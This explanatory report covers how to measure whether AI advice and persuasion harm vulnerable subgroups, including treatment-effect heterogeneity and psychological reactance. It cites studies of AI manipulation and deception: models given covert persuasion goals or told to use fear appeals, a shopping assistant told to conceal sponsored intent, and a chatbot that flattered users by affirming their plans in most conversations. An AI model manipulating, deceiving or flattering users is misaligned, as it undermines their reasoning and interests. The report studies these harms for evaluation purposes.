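# Evaluating AI advice and persuasion for harmful effects on vulnerable subgroups

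## How a good average can hide harm to a group

People ask AI assistants how to budget, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or which of two jobs to take, and the replies change what some of them believe and do. To find out whether an assistant does good, researchers usually run a randomized trial. They randomly assign people to either the assistant or a comparison condition, such as no advice, a page of static text, or a chat about a neutral subject. They then compare how people in the two conditions fare on average.

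An assistant can do well on average in a trial and still leave some users worse off. In this report, harm means a worse outcome than the same person or group would have had under the comparison condition. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of online experiments, argues for estimating effects for different kinds of people as well as for everyone together, because a good average can hide such harm. The separate estimates are harder to get.

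### Advice, nudges, persuasion and manipulation

A woman with £3,000 of credit-card debt and £2,000 in savings asks an assistant what to do with the savings. If the assistant compares the interest rates and recommends paying down the card, it is giving advice, a recommendation that she asked for and is free to ignore. If it opens a repayment form with the larger monthly sum already filled in, that is a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. If she replies that she would rather keep her savings, and the assistant argues back with correct figures on what the delay will cost, it is persuading her with reasons and evidence. If it invents a low-rate offer that ends tonight, or uses her shame about the debt to pressure her until she gives in, it is manipulating her, which means influencing her by bypassing or impairing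 her reasoning.

Some kinds of influence are harder to classify as manipulation than the examples suggest. A surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate will probably get more of them to agree than one who mentions a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers this with a good analogy. Some bumping is inevitable on a crowded subway car, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door. Philosophers have not agreed on which nudges manipulate, or even on what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. The popular idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits deception well but does not fit nagging and guilt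 trips, which the target can easily see.

Disclosed influence can be stronger than hidden influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. When the assistant labelled these products as sponsored, 55.5% of participants chose one, not significantly fewer than when it promoted them freely with no label. The share fell to 40.7% when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent.

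To find out who gets hurt, it helps to separate the method of influence from its result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, which is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, when the researchers had told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. A count of manipulative messages is therefore a poor measure of what happened to the people who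 read them, and it misses the harm that honest, well-meant advice can do.

### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person using potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. For person $i$, $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome she would have with the assistant, and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome she would have under the comparison condition. The assistant's effect on her is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. If higher scores are better, a negative effect means harm. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. For example, if a woman planned her budget with the assistant, we can't observe how she would have done without it.

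Averages get around this. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over everyone in the trial:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Because chance decided who got the assistant, the two sets of people resemble each other apart from luck, and the gap between their mean scores estimates the ATE. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean difference among people who share given characteristics $x$, which might be an age band, a level of debt or several things at once:

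$$\text{CATE}(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the conditional effects, each weighted by the share of people it applies to. A small group gets little weight, so the ATE can hide harm to it.

Suppose 1,000 people use a money assistant, and the outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for financial security three months later. For 800 of them the assistant adds 4 points. The other 200 were behind on a loan when they started, and each of them loses 6 points. The average effect is

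$$\frac{800 \times 4 - 200 \times 6}{1000} = +2$$

One user in five is worse off, and by more than the typical user gained, yet the average change of +2 makes the assistant look effective. The average would also be +2 if every user had gained 2 points, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations.

The average also depends on the mix of users. If a share $p$ of users are behind on a loan, the average effect is $4(1-p) - 6p$, or $4 - 10p$.

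| Share of users behind on a loan | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 5% | +3.5 |
| 20% | +2 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | −2 |

The assistant and its effect on each kind of user are the same in every row. A developer might measure an average effect of +3.5 on an online panel where few people have missed a payment, then license the product to a debt charity where most clients have missed one and the average effect is harmful. Conversely, a trial at the charity could lead the developer to abandon a product that would have helped most of the public.

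Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in the UK, the US and India, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. These comparisons measured how often people changed their beliefs or acted, with the conditions pooled, so they do not show that the model's effect differed between countries. Indian participants may simply have answered differently whatever they read. Even so, the differences are reason enough to check whether a result from one country holds in another before relying on it there.

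### Unequal benefit, no benefit and reversal

Effects can differ between groups without harming anyone. If 800 users each gain 4 points and the other 200 each gain 1, the benefit is unequal and the average change is +3.4. If the 200 gain nothing, the average is +3.2. The smaller group is harmed only if its members lose points, and the average across all 1,000 users can still be positive when they do.

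Statisticians call a difference in the size of an effect between groups a quantitative interaction. A standard example, given in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, is the drug tamoxifen, which helps women with early breast cancer whether or not their tumours carry oestrogen receptors, but helps those with the receptors more. A difference in sign is a qualitative interaction. The same paper also uses this term when a treatment that helps one subgroup is ineffective in another. *Quint*, which describes software for finding such subgroups, reserves it for a true reversal, where treatment A is better for some people and treatment B for others. The stricter definition is better for safety evaluations, because a group that gets nothing out of an assistant has lost time, and the case for restricting its access is weak.

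Reversals, where a group does worse with the assistant than without it, are also worth singling out because they appear whether effects are measured as ratios or as differences. Which of two groups benefits more can depend on that choice. Suppose an assistant raises the share of people who pay their bills on time from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 60% in another. The first group gained more as a ratio (2 times against 1.5), but the second gained more as a difference (20 percentage points against 10).

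They also seem to be uncommon, at least in medicine, and hard to distinguish from chance. *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide for Hypertension Treatment After Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports a trial of two blood-pressure drugs. Which drug worked better appeared to depend on whether the patient had already had a heart attack or stroke. The investigators had planned the subgroup analysis, and the result survived a correction for multiple tests, but they still warned that it might be due to chance. A possible example with AI advice is a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which the weaker businesses appeared to do worse with the assistant.

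### Who counts as vulnerable

It can matter who the 200 are, even if the total harm is the same. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of a single identifiable population, such as poor African-Americans. Most of us would feel quite differently about the two. Their formal version adds a penalty whenever a group's average harm exceeds the average for everyone by some margin, but somebody must list the groups in advance.

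A vulnerable subgroup is a group more likely than others to suffer harm. Such groups can be defined by a lasting trait, such as age, disability or chronic illness, or by a situation, such as debt, bereavement or a crisis. European law uses both. The AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend the last category to passing circumstances such as temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness. They exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it, although exploiting a lonely person may still fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulation. Evaluators can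 still treat lonely people as a vulnerable subgroup, since loneliness seems like a state in which someone might rely too heavily on a conversational assistant.

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, treat everyone who uses digital services as vulnerable, because vulnerability arises from an imbalance of power between the person and the system. Taken literally, this leaves a trial with no subgroup to test. But it also suggests that the same person may be safe with one assistant and unsafe with another, which lists of traits miss.

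Vulnerability can therefore be defined by how people respond to influence. Some people defer to nearly anything an assistant recommends, and others resist good advice because it feels like an order. Either habit can harm them. Psychologists measure the tendency to defer with questionnaires such as the 30-item susceptibility scale in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants in that study completed the scale after their conversations with the assistant. To use susceptibility as a moderator, meaning a characteristic with which the effect varies, researchers should measure it before the conversations, because talking to a persuasive assistant may change how persuadable people think they are.

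Demographic data often will not reveal this kind of vulnerability. Suppose the 200 people who lose 6 points in the earlier example are the deferential ones, whatever their debts, and they are spread evenly across ages and sexes. Then they make up 20% of every age band, and each band shows an average effect of +2. Even if they made up 30% of the over-65s, that group would still gain 1 point on average. A researcher who split the data by age and sex would find no harmed group.

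The evidence on persuasion fits this pattern, though indirectly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether any of 14 demographic, political or psychological characteristics of the person being persuaded changed AI's advantage over human persuaders. Their experiments on attitudes used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After correction for multiple tests, two characteristics did: prior attitude (an advantage of 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th) and prior knowledge of the issue (7.0 against 5.4). People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain some of the difference by prior attitude. Because the study measured AI's lead over humans, a group that both AI and humans persuade easily would not stand out in the results.

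Intuition about traits can also point the wrong way. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had an assistant argue against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, without trusting it more. Anyone choosing a group to protect by common sense would probably have picked the others. (Self-rated literacy may be partly confidence, of course.)

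### Worse than what, and on which measure

Suppose the users who were behind on a loan score 54 with the assistant. If they would have scored 60 after a session with a human debt adviser, the assistant left them 6 points worse off than the adviser would have. If they would have scored 50 with no advice, it left them 4 points better off than no advice. The same result can therefore count as harm or benefit, depending on the comparison. A charity considering replacing its advisers needs the first comparison, while the second suits a town that has none.

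Beckers and colleagues give a medical example in which the number of patients harmed depends on what a treatment is compared with. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10%, the patients it kills who would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues prefer to take a cure as the default and to compare the treatments with each other as well. If the two treatments work independently, Treatment 1 then harms 16%, the share who die under it but would have lived under Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%. They object to the no-treatment default because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Similarly, if an evaluator always compares an assistant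 with no advice, withholding a useful assistant can never count as harm.

A model can also look weak because the material it is compared with is persuasive. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, some people discussed a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. They were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who turned over cards on a screen. The health cards carried text presented as reviews from a focus group, and they moved people more than the cards in the finance and policy studies did. The model's weaker result may therefore be partly due to how persuasive the health cards were.

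The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the same research, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs on health and public policy less than others did, but were more willing to commit money or take a further step. Whether they were the more influenced group therefore depends on which outcome is used. In the shopping study, people whom the assistant had steered to a sponsored product turned down a cash alternative as often as people whom nobody had tried to persuade, so by their own valuation they had lost nothing. That measure doesn't show whether they paid too much or bought something that suited them worse, so a group could do well on it and still be harmed in those ways.

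## Psychological reactance and how it is measured

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the concept in 1966 to explain, among other things, why children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents tell them and why propaganda often fails. His theory would also explain why some people resist good advice and end up worse off.

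### From a threatened freedom to defiance

The theory has four steps, which *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) sets out in causal order. Suppose a man drinks wine with dinner most evenings. First, he believes that he is free to choose whether to drink. Second, his doctor tells him that he has to stop, which threatens that freedom. Third, he feels an unpleasant urge to get it back. Fourth, he restores it in one of several ways. He can pour himself a glass, decide that the doctor is self-righteous and exaggerates the risks, or give up the wine but assert some other freedom, such as by skipping the daily walk she also recommended. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), in their research review *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, add that people may become hostile or find the forbidden thing more attractive than before.

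Reactance depends on having a freedom to defend, so an order not to drink shouldn't bother a patient on a ward where nobody may drink. Reactance can also change behavior the advice didn't address, which makes the effects of advice hard to measure. If a researcher records only how much wine a man drinks, the advice will look like a complete success if he stops drinking but also stops going for walks.

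People can react against advice they agree with. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell Brehm's example of a Mr Smith, who usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes putters in his workshop. One Sunday his wife announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. Golf loses its appeal, and he wants to be in the workshop.

The strength of the reaction depends mainly on how much the freedom matters to the person and how serious the threat seems. The doctor's order should provoke more reactance if she forbids all alcohol than if she forbids only wine. Brehm also found more reactance when someone directed a restriction at a person, such as a boss's order, than when the restriction was impersonal, such as a shop running out of an ice cream flavour. People can also react when they only suspect that someone is restricting them.

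Giving reasons for a restriction may delay reactance without preventing it. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined that they could not visit a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rates rose immediately when the refusal seemed arbitrary, and later when it came with reasons. People also tend to talk themselves into accepting a restriction that is certain to take effect, but resist one that might not. Advice nearly always resembles the uncertain kind, because the person can still ignore it.

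Culture may affect which threats people react to. In one set of studies in the same review, people from individualistic cultures reacted more to threats to their personal freedom, such as a request to lend out their own business car, while people from collectivist cultures reacted more when the request affected their whole group.

Advice is a milder form of pressure than an order, so the theory might not cover it. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested whether it does in a web experiment with 955 people. In the theory's core sequence, a perceived threat produces reactance, which then shapes the response. They found strong evidence for this sequence over the alternatives they compared it with.

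### Anger and counter-arguing

Brehm regarded reactance as a hypothetical state that nobody could measure directly. Researchers therefore had to infer it from behaviour, which is circular if they then use reactance to explain that behaviour. In 2005 two communication researchers, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, tried to avoid this problem in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*. They had students read a message urging them to floss or, in a parallel study, to limit their drinking. Some versions were forceful and left the reader little choice, while others made the case more gently.

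The students then rated whether the message had threatened their freedom to choose, or had tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them or pressure them. They also rated how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down whatever came to mind while reading. Independent raters coded these thoughts as supportive, neutral or negative.

Dillard and Shen used the answers to compare four models of what happens between the threat and the reader's attitude:

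- reactance consists of negative thoughts alone;
- reactance consists of anger alone;
- anger and negative thoughts are separate reactions, each with its own effect on attitude;
- anger and negative thoughts are signs of a single underlying state, and that state affects attitude.

Each model implies a different pattern of correlations between the measures. The single-state model, called the "intertwined" model, fitted best in both studies. It also fitted best in Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 20 studies. Most researchers have since measured reactance as anger combined with negative thoughts.

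There is also a common-sense reason to measure both negative thoughts and anger. Someone whose reasoning is sound will still have negative thoughts about a message if she notices a mistake in it. Measuring anger helps to distinguish reactance from such ordinary disagreement, though not perfectly, because bad arguments annoy people too.

Coding thousands of written comments is slow, so researchers often use quicker measures. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* (Cho, Thrasher and colleagues, 2016) surveyed smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States and measured only anger, because reliable coding across several languages was impractical. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, instead had viewers rate whether their thoughts had been mostly unfavorable, negative or bad. "Reactance" scores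 from different studies can therefore measure rather different things.

### Scales for people and scales for messages

Trait reactance is a person's lasting tendency to experience reactance. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire by the psychologist Sung-Mook Hong, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Researchers can give the questionnaire before a trial and use the score as a moderator.

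Psychologists still disagree about what the questionnaire measures. Steindl and colleagues report that one team cut the original 18 items to 10 that measure a single tendency, while another found two tendencies, one emotional and one cognitive. If there are two, people with the same total score may respond to advice differently.

A high score on Hong's scale doesn't show that a particular message made someone react. For that, researchers need a scale about the message. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2017), in *A brief measure of reactance to health warnings*, reduced a 27-item questionnaire to three statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

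- "This warning is trying to manipulate me"
- "The health effect on this warning is overblown"
- "This warning annoys me"

The three statements roughly cover threat, counter-arguing and anger. Hall and colleagues tested them in two studies. In the first, 2,149 American smokers carried either text warnings or pictures of smoking-related harm on their own cigarette packs for four weeks. In the second, 1,413 people saw warnings online. In the first study, the short score was closely associated with the long one (a standardized coefficient of 0.85) and was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between the first visit and a week later. The three answers were less consistent with one another in the online study, where Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was only 0.65.

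Smokers with more trait reactance also reacted more to the warnings, but the relationship was weak. The standardized coefficient was 0.32 in the first study, which implies that the trait accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in smokers' reactions. A trial that measured only the trait would therefore miss many of the people who got angry.

Smokers who showed more reactance to the warnings at the start had weaker intentions to quit four weeks later and lower odds of having stopped themselves from smoking a cigarette (odds ratio 0.82). They also smoked very slightly more cigarettes per day. Adjusting for how much people wanted to quit at the start made little difference to the result for intentions. But reactance was not randomly assigned, so smokers who showed more of it may have differed from the rest in some other way that made quitting harder.

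The wording of the scale's statements also causes a problem if researchers use it for conversations with an assistant, because a person may agree with a statement when it is accurate. Someone who agrees that an assistant is trying to manipulate her may be right, and "overblown" is a fair description of an exaggerated risk. A high score could therefore reflect either reactance or an accurate judgment of a bad message, so researchers need to check the quality of the messages separately.

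### A warning can annoy people and still work

Cigarette warnings show that a message can provoke more reactance and still work better, so a high score on the scale is not enough reason to discard it. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pooled experiments that compared pictorial warnings with text warnings. Pictorial warnings did better on 12 of the 17 outcomes in the analysis, even though they provoked more reactance. The difference in reactance was half a standard deviation across four studies with 14,324 participants, but it varied a lot between studies.

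This is compatible with the finding that smokers who showed more reactance were less inclined to quit. Suppose a picture adds 6 points to a smoker's motivation to quit by making the disease vivid, and subtracts 2 points by annoying him. Compared with plain text, the picture leaves him more annoyed but also 4 points more motivated. Reactance here is a mediator, a step between the message and the outcome, and it weakens an effect that remains positive overall. Hall and colleagues note that effective messages often provoke reactance, so reactance alone is a poor basis for choosing between messages.

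### Recommendations that people acted against

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran the clearest experiments on advice that produces the opposite choice. All four used undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 130 students read about four possible granola bars. Bar C tasted better than bar B and had fewer calories, so nobody had a good reason to prefer B. Bar A was also a sensible choice, because it tasted slightly worse than C but had far fewer calories. The students then read an unsolicited recommendation for or against bar B or bar C, either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a shopper at a taste test in a mall.

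When the magazine recommended bar C, 70.6% of students chose it, compared with 92.9% when the magazine recommended against it. Students advised against bar C by the magazine also found the decision harder and were less satisfied with it. The shopper's opinion made almost no difference (60.0% versus 58.8%). If the students had merely thought the magazine's advice was wrong, they could have ignored it as they ignored the shopper's, but they were more likely to choose bar C when the magazine recommended against it.

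In the second experiment, some of the 90 students believed that they might receive the bar they picked, while others believed that any bar they received would be chosen at random. After the magazine had warned against bar C, 95.0% of students with a real choice picked it, compared with 44.4% of those without one. This fits Brehm's first step, since students without a real choice had no freedom to defend. It also fits another explanation, that people think harder about a choice that counts.

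In the third experiment, Fitzsimons and Lehmann measured trait reactance in 119 students with an 11-item version of Hong's scale and split them at the median. The percentages are the shares who chose bar C:

| Trait reactance | Magazine recommended bar C | Magazine recommended against bar C |
|---|---|---|
| High | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Low | 62.5% | 35.7% |

The low scorers followed the advice and the high scorers defied it. Across both groups, about 58% of students chose bar C whichever advice they read, so an analyst who looked only at the average would have concluded that the recommendation had no effect.

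In the fourth experiment, participants chose between cars, with advice from *Car and Driver* magazine. Among high scorers, 92.0% chose one car when the magazine had warned against it, compared with 47.1% when the magazine had recommended it. Low scorers barely responded to the advice, so the experiment replicated the high scorers' defiance but not the low scorers' compliance.

These results are striking, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. Each cell of the table has only about 30 students. The students filled in Hong's scale after making their choice, and someone who has just defied an expert may well describe himself as resistant. However, judging by the percentages, high scorers were about equally common under both kinds of recommendation in the third experiment, so the advice itself probably didn't shift the scores much. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred reactance from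 the pattern of choices, without asking whether the recommendation felt like a threat or made anyone angry.

There was also no control group without advice, so the gap between 53.3% and 79.3% among high scorers could mean that the warning pushed students towards bar C, that the endorsement pushed them away from it, or both. The closest thing to a baseline is the group in the first experiment who read the shopper's opinion. About 60% of them chose bar C, which suggests that the magazine's warning did push people towards it.

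Even then, it isn't obvious that the students who defied the magazine were harmed, because Bar C was a good bar. The main drawback for them was a more difficult and less satisfying decision. A boomerang effect is movement in the direction opposite to the one a message recommends, and whether it harms people depends on whether the message was right.

### Boomerangs without anger

People can do the opposite of what a message intends even when they don't feel that anybody has threatened their freedom. A well-known example comes from home energy reports, which tell households how their electricity use compares with their neighbours'. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz et al., 2007) describes an experiment with about 290 households in San Marcos, California. After learning the neighbourhood average, households that had been using more electricity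 than average cut back, but those that had been using less increased their use.

Reactance is a poor explanation for the increase, because telling a family that it uses less electricity than its neighbours is neither an order nor a criticism. The family more likely took the average as normal and drifted towards it. Schultz and colleagues prevented most of this drift by drawing a smiling face on low users' notices to signal approval. If families had been reacting to a threat to their freedom, the natural remedy would have been softer wording or a reminder that the choice was theirs.

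Some of the drift could have been regression to the mean, which would have happened without the notices. A household that used very little electricity in the weeks before the study may have been away for some of them, and its use would rise again once everyone was home. The results for low users who received a smiling face suggest that this doesn't explain all of the drift, because their use should have risen just as much.

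Political ideology is harder to interpret. In a 2010 working paper on a large randomized trial of home electricity reports in California, the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated that the reports cut electricity use by 3% in Democratic households that paid for renewable energy, gave to environmental groups and lived in liberal neighbourhoods. They estimated a 1% increase in Republican households that neither paid for renewable energy nor gave to environmental groups, which would be a reversal. The 2013 published version, *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology*, had a milder headline result, that the reports were two to four times more effective with liberals than with conservatives. This is unequal benefit rather than a reversal, and a utility would respond to it quite differently.

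Conservatives were also more likely to opt out of the reports and to say they disliked them. This may be reactance, but a household that cares less about saving energy would also respond less to the report and find it a nuisance. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without a measure of perceived threat or anger, taken soon after people read the report.

### Three results to measure separately

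Suppose researchers test advice on setting up a debt repayment plan. Of the people given no advice, 20% set one up, compared with 35% of those given gentle advice and 28% of those given forceful advice. Many people in the forceful group also report being annoyed. The forceful advice provoked reactance and persuaded fewer people than the gentle advice, but it still worked better than no advice. It would have had a boomerang effect only if fewer than 20% of that group had set up a plan.

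These different results need different measurements. Detecting felt reactance requires comparing ratings of threat, anger and negative thoughts between conditions. Detecting weaker persuasion requires a second version of the advice that differs only in the feature that might provoke people. Detecting a true boomerang requires a comparison condition without the advice and a record of what people did or came to believe. A study that compares two versions of the advice without a no-advice condition, like Fitzsimons and Lehmann's, cannot show whether people ended up worse off than they would have without advice.

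A message can increase felt reactance while still moving beliefs in the intended direction. In Polish research reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence ...*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) told some participants that 97% of medical scientists agree that COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective. Others read that 97% consider oral hygiene essential for dental health. In the third study, with 1,051 adults in June 2022, the vaccine message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by around 10 percentage points. It also raised reactance scores by 0.42 points, a bit under half a standard deviation. The rise in reactance was larger among people who distrusted scientists.

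Attitudes to vaccination did not detectably change. Among participants who answered the same questions before and after the message, the effect on support for vaccine policies was −0.01 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03, so an average fall of more than about 0.07 points is unlikely. Czarnek and Kossowska found no consistent evidence that the effect on attitudes differed by ideology or trust in scientists. People with higher reactance scores did not become less supportive of vaccination after reading the message, although this analysis was exploratory.

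The rise in reactance may be partly due to the comparison with dental hygiene, which, unlike vaccination, was not politically contested in Poland in 2022. Some participants may have been annoyed to read about COVID-19 vaccines again, whatever the message said about scientific agreement.

Meta-analyses have found similar results to the Polish study. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2023) pooled experiments on messages about the scientific consensus on climate change and concluded that the messages may cause reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence that they backfire. Together with the results for cigarette warnings, this suggests that messages often make people feel reactance and that reactance can weaken their effect, but that it is uncommon for them to backfire on average. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025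 experiment in which an AI interviewer's unsolicited advice to cut down on social media also worked on average.

These findings don't show how often individual people boomerang, because a meta-analysis of averages can miss people who move in opposite directions, as the students in the granola-bar experiment did. Diaries come closer to measuring individual responses. Küng, Bierbauer and colleagues (2026) analysed three weeks of daily reports from 137 heart patients and 71 people trying to quit smoking in *Does preference for self-reliance moderate associations of health-related social control ...*. Participants rated how far they had done "exactly the opposite" of what others wanted that day. The average rating was very low, at 0.17 out of 5 for the heart patients and 0.46 for the smokers.

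Participants' ratings tended to be higher on days when someone close to them had nagged or reproached them more than usual. Motion sensors showed that the heart patients also exercised less on those days. The smokers reported more defiance but were no more likely to fail a breath test for carbon monoxide. The heart patients' inactivity may also have prompted the nagging, rather than the other way around.

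## Do people react against AI advisers?

Psychologists developed reactance theory by studying how people respond to other people and to warnings written by people. An AI adviser might provoke less reactance than a human one, because it has no authority over the user, who can ignore it without giving offence. Or it might provoke more, because people may resent being corrected by a machine. Several experiments are relevant, though few measured both what people felt and what they then did.

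### Bossy wording and AI campaigners

Tone seems to matter for chatbots much as it does for doctors. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had 158 people imagine themselves in two situations and tell a chatbot about a plan that went against standard advice, such as having a burger, fries and a coke. A direct version of the chatbot told them not to eat that and to eat fruit, vegetables and grains instead. A polite version asked whether they had considered a healthier meal. A third used "verbal leakage", letting its disapproval slip out and then correcting itself ("Um, so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options").

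The direct chatbot provoked more reactance than the polite one and left people less inclined to follow the advice. Verbal leakage also provoked reactance, but it persuaded people better than the direct version, and they found it funnier and more surprising. Some found the polite chatbot boring. Cox and colleagues measured how much reactance people felt and what they intended to do in imaginary situations, and every participant received some kind of feedback. The experiment can therefore show that direct wording persuades less, but not that it causes a boomerang effect.

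*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue. The campaign wanted either to inform people or to persuade them, and would speak to people through either a human or an AI chatbot. Participants only read these descriptions and did not talk to a real chatbot.

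Outreach that aimed to persuade raised perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.79 in the UK, or about half a standard deviation. Using AI raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. People also rated AI outreach more than half a point less acceptable, but they were just as willing to take part in it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that persuasion would feel even worse when it came from an AI, but found no sign of this in either country. They suggest that people mainly object to AI outreach because it breaks a norm about who should do political campaigning. People can object for that reason without feeling that a chatbot threatens their own freedom.

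The experiment does point to a possible subgroup, people who already thought AI was risky before they read about the campaign. In the US, using AI added 0.14 points more to participants' sense of threat for each point higher they had rated its risk. The British estimate was smaller (0.08) and could easily be due to chance. Using AI added less to the sense of threat among British participants who usually avoided political conversations, and they were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human.

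### A live conversation about real money

People who talk to an AI adviser may find it less annoying than a human one. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in a real lottery decided how they would split a £97 prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers, so only about 420 people made the decision.

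Participants rated the AI more rational than the human advisers (5.8 against 4.5 out of 7) and more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4), and its advice more convincing. The human advisers were not professionals and put in less effort, writing an average of 65 words per conversation compared with 525 for the AI.

Participants also rated three statements adapted from Hall and colleagues' short reactance scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

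| Statement | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor annoyed me | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| The advisor was exaggerating | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| This advisor tried to manipulate me | 1.41 | 1.58 |

The differences in annoyance and exaggeration were statistically significant, but the difference in manipulation was not. Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. When Maier and colleagues excluded those who did not, the first two differences were no longer significant either. This may be because the sample was smaller, or because some people were annoyed at what they took to be a bot.

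The low scores for the AI are less reassuring than they look, because it gave people little to resist. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. People who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether it was human or AI. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested a donation, the average suggestion was £37. An assistant that urged everyone to give away the full prize might well have annoyed people more.

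Donations did not differ detectably. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. However, the test statistic comparing the AI with no advice implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more, so a fall of several pounds is quite possible. People with an adviser also stated a provisional amount before the chat, while people without one did not, so the advice was not the only difference between the groups.

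A few participants cut their planned donations sharply, two by £96 and £73 after talking to the AI and two by £97 and £56 after talking to a human. They may have been defying the adviser, but they may just as well have found a good reason to keep the money. It is also unclear whether a smaller donation harms the person who makes it.

### People who gave less after an AI predicted their choice

In an earlier experiment, an AI did appear to change how much people gave to a stranger. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) had 754 people divide 200 points, worth £2, between themselves and a stranger, a task economists call a dictator game. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used details such as age, income and religion to predict whether a person would give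 at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was right 62% of the time when the researchers tested it on earlier decisions.

Some participants saw a prediction of their decision before they made it, for example "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." They gave 31.5% of the points on average, compared with 35.8% among people who saw no prediction, a difference of about 9p.

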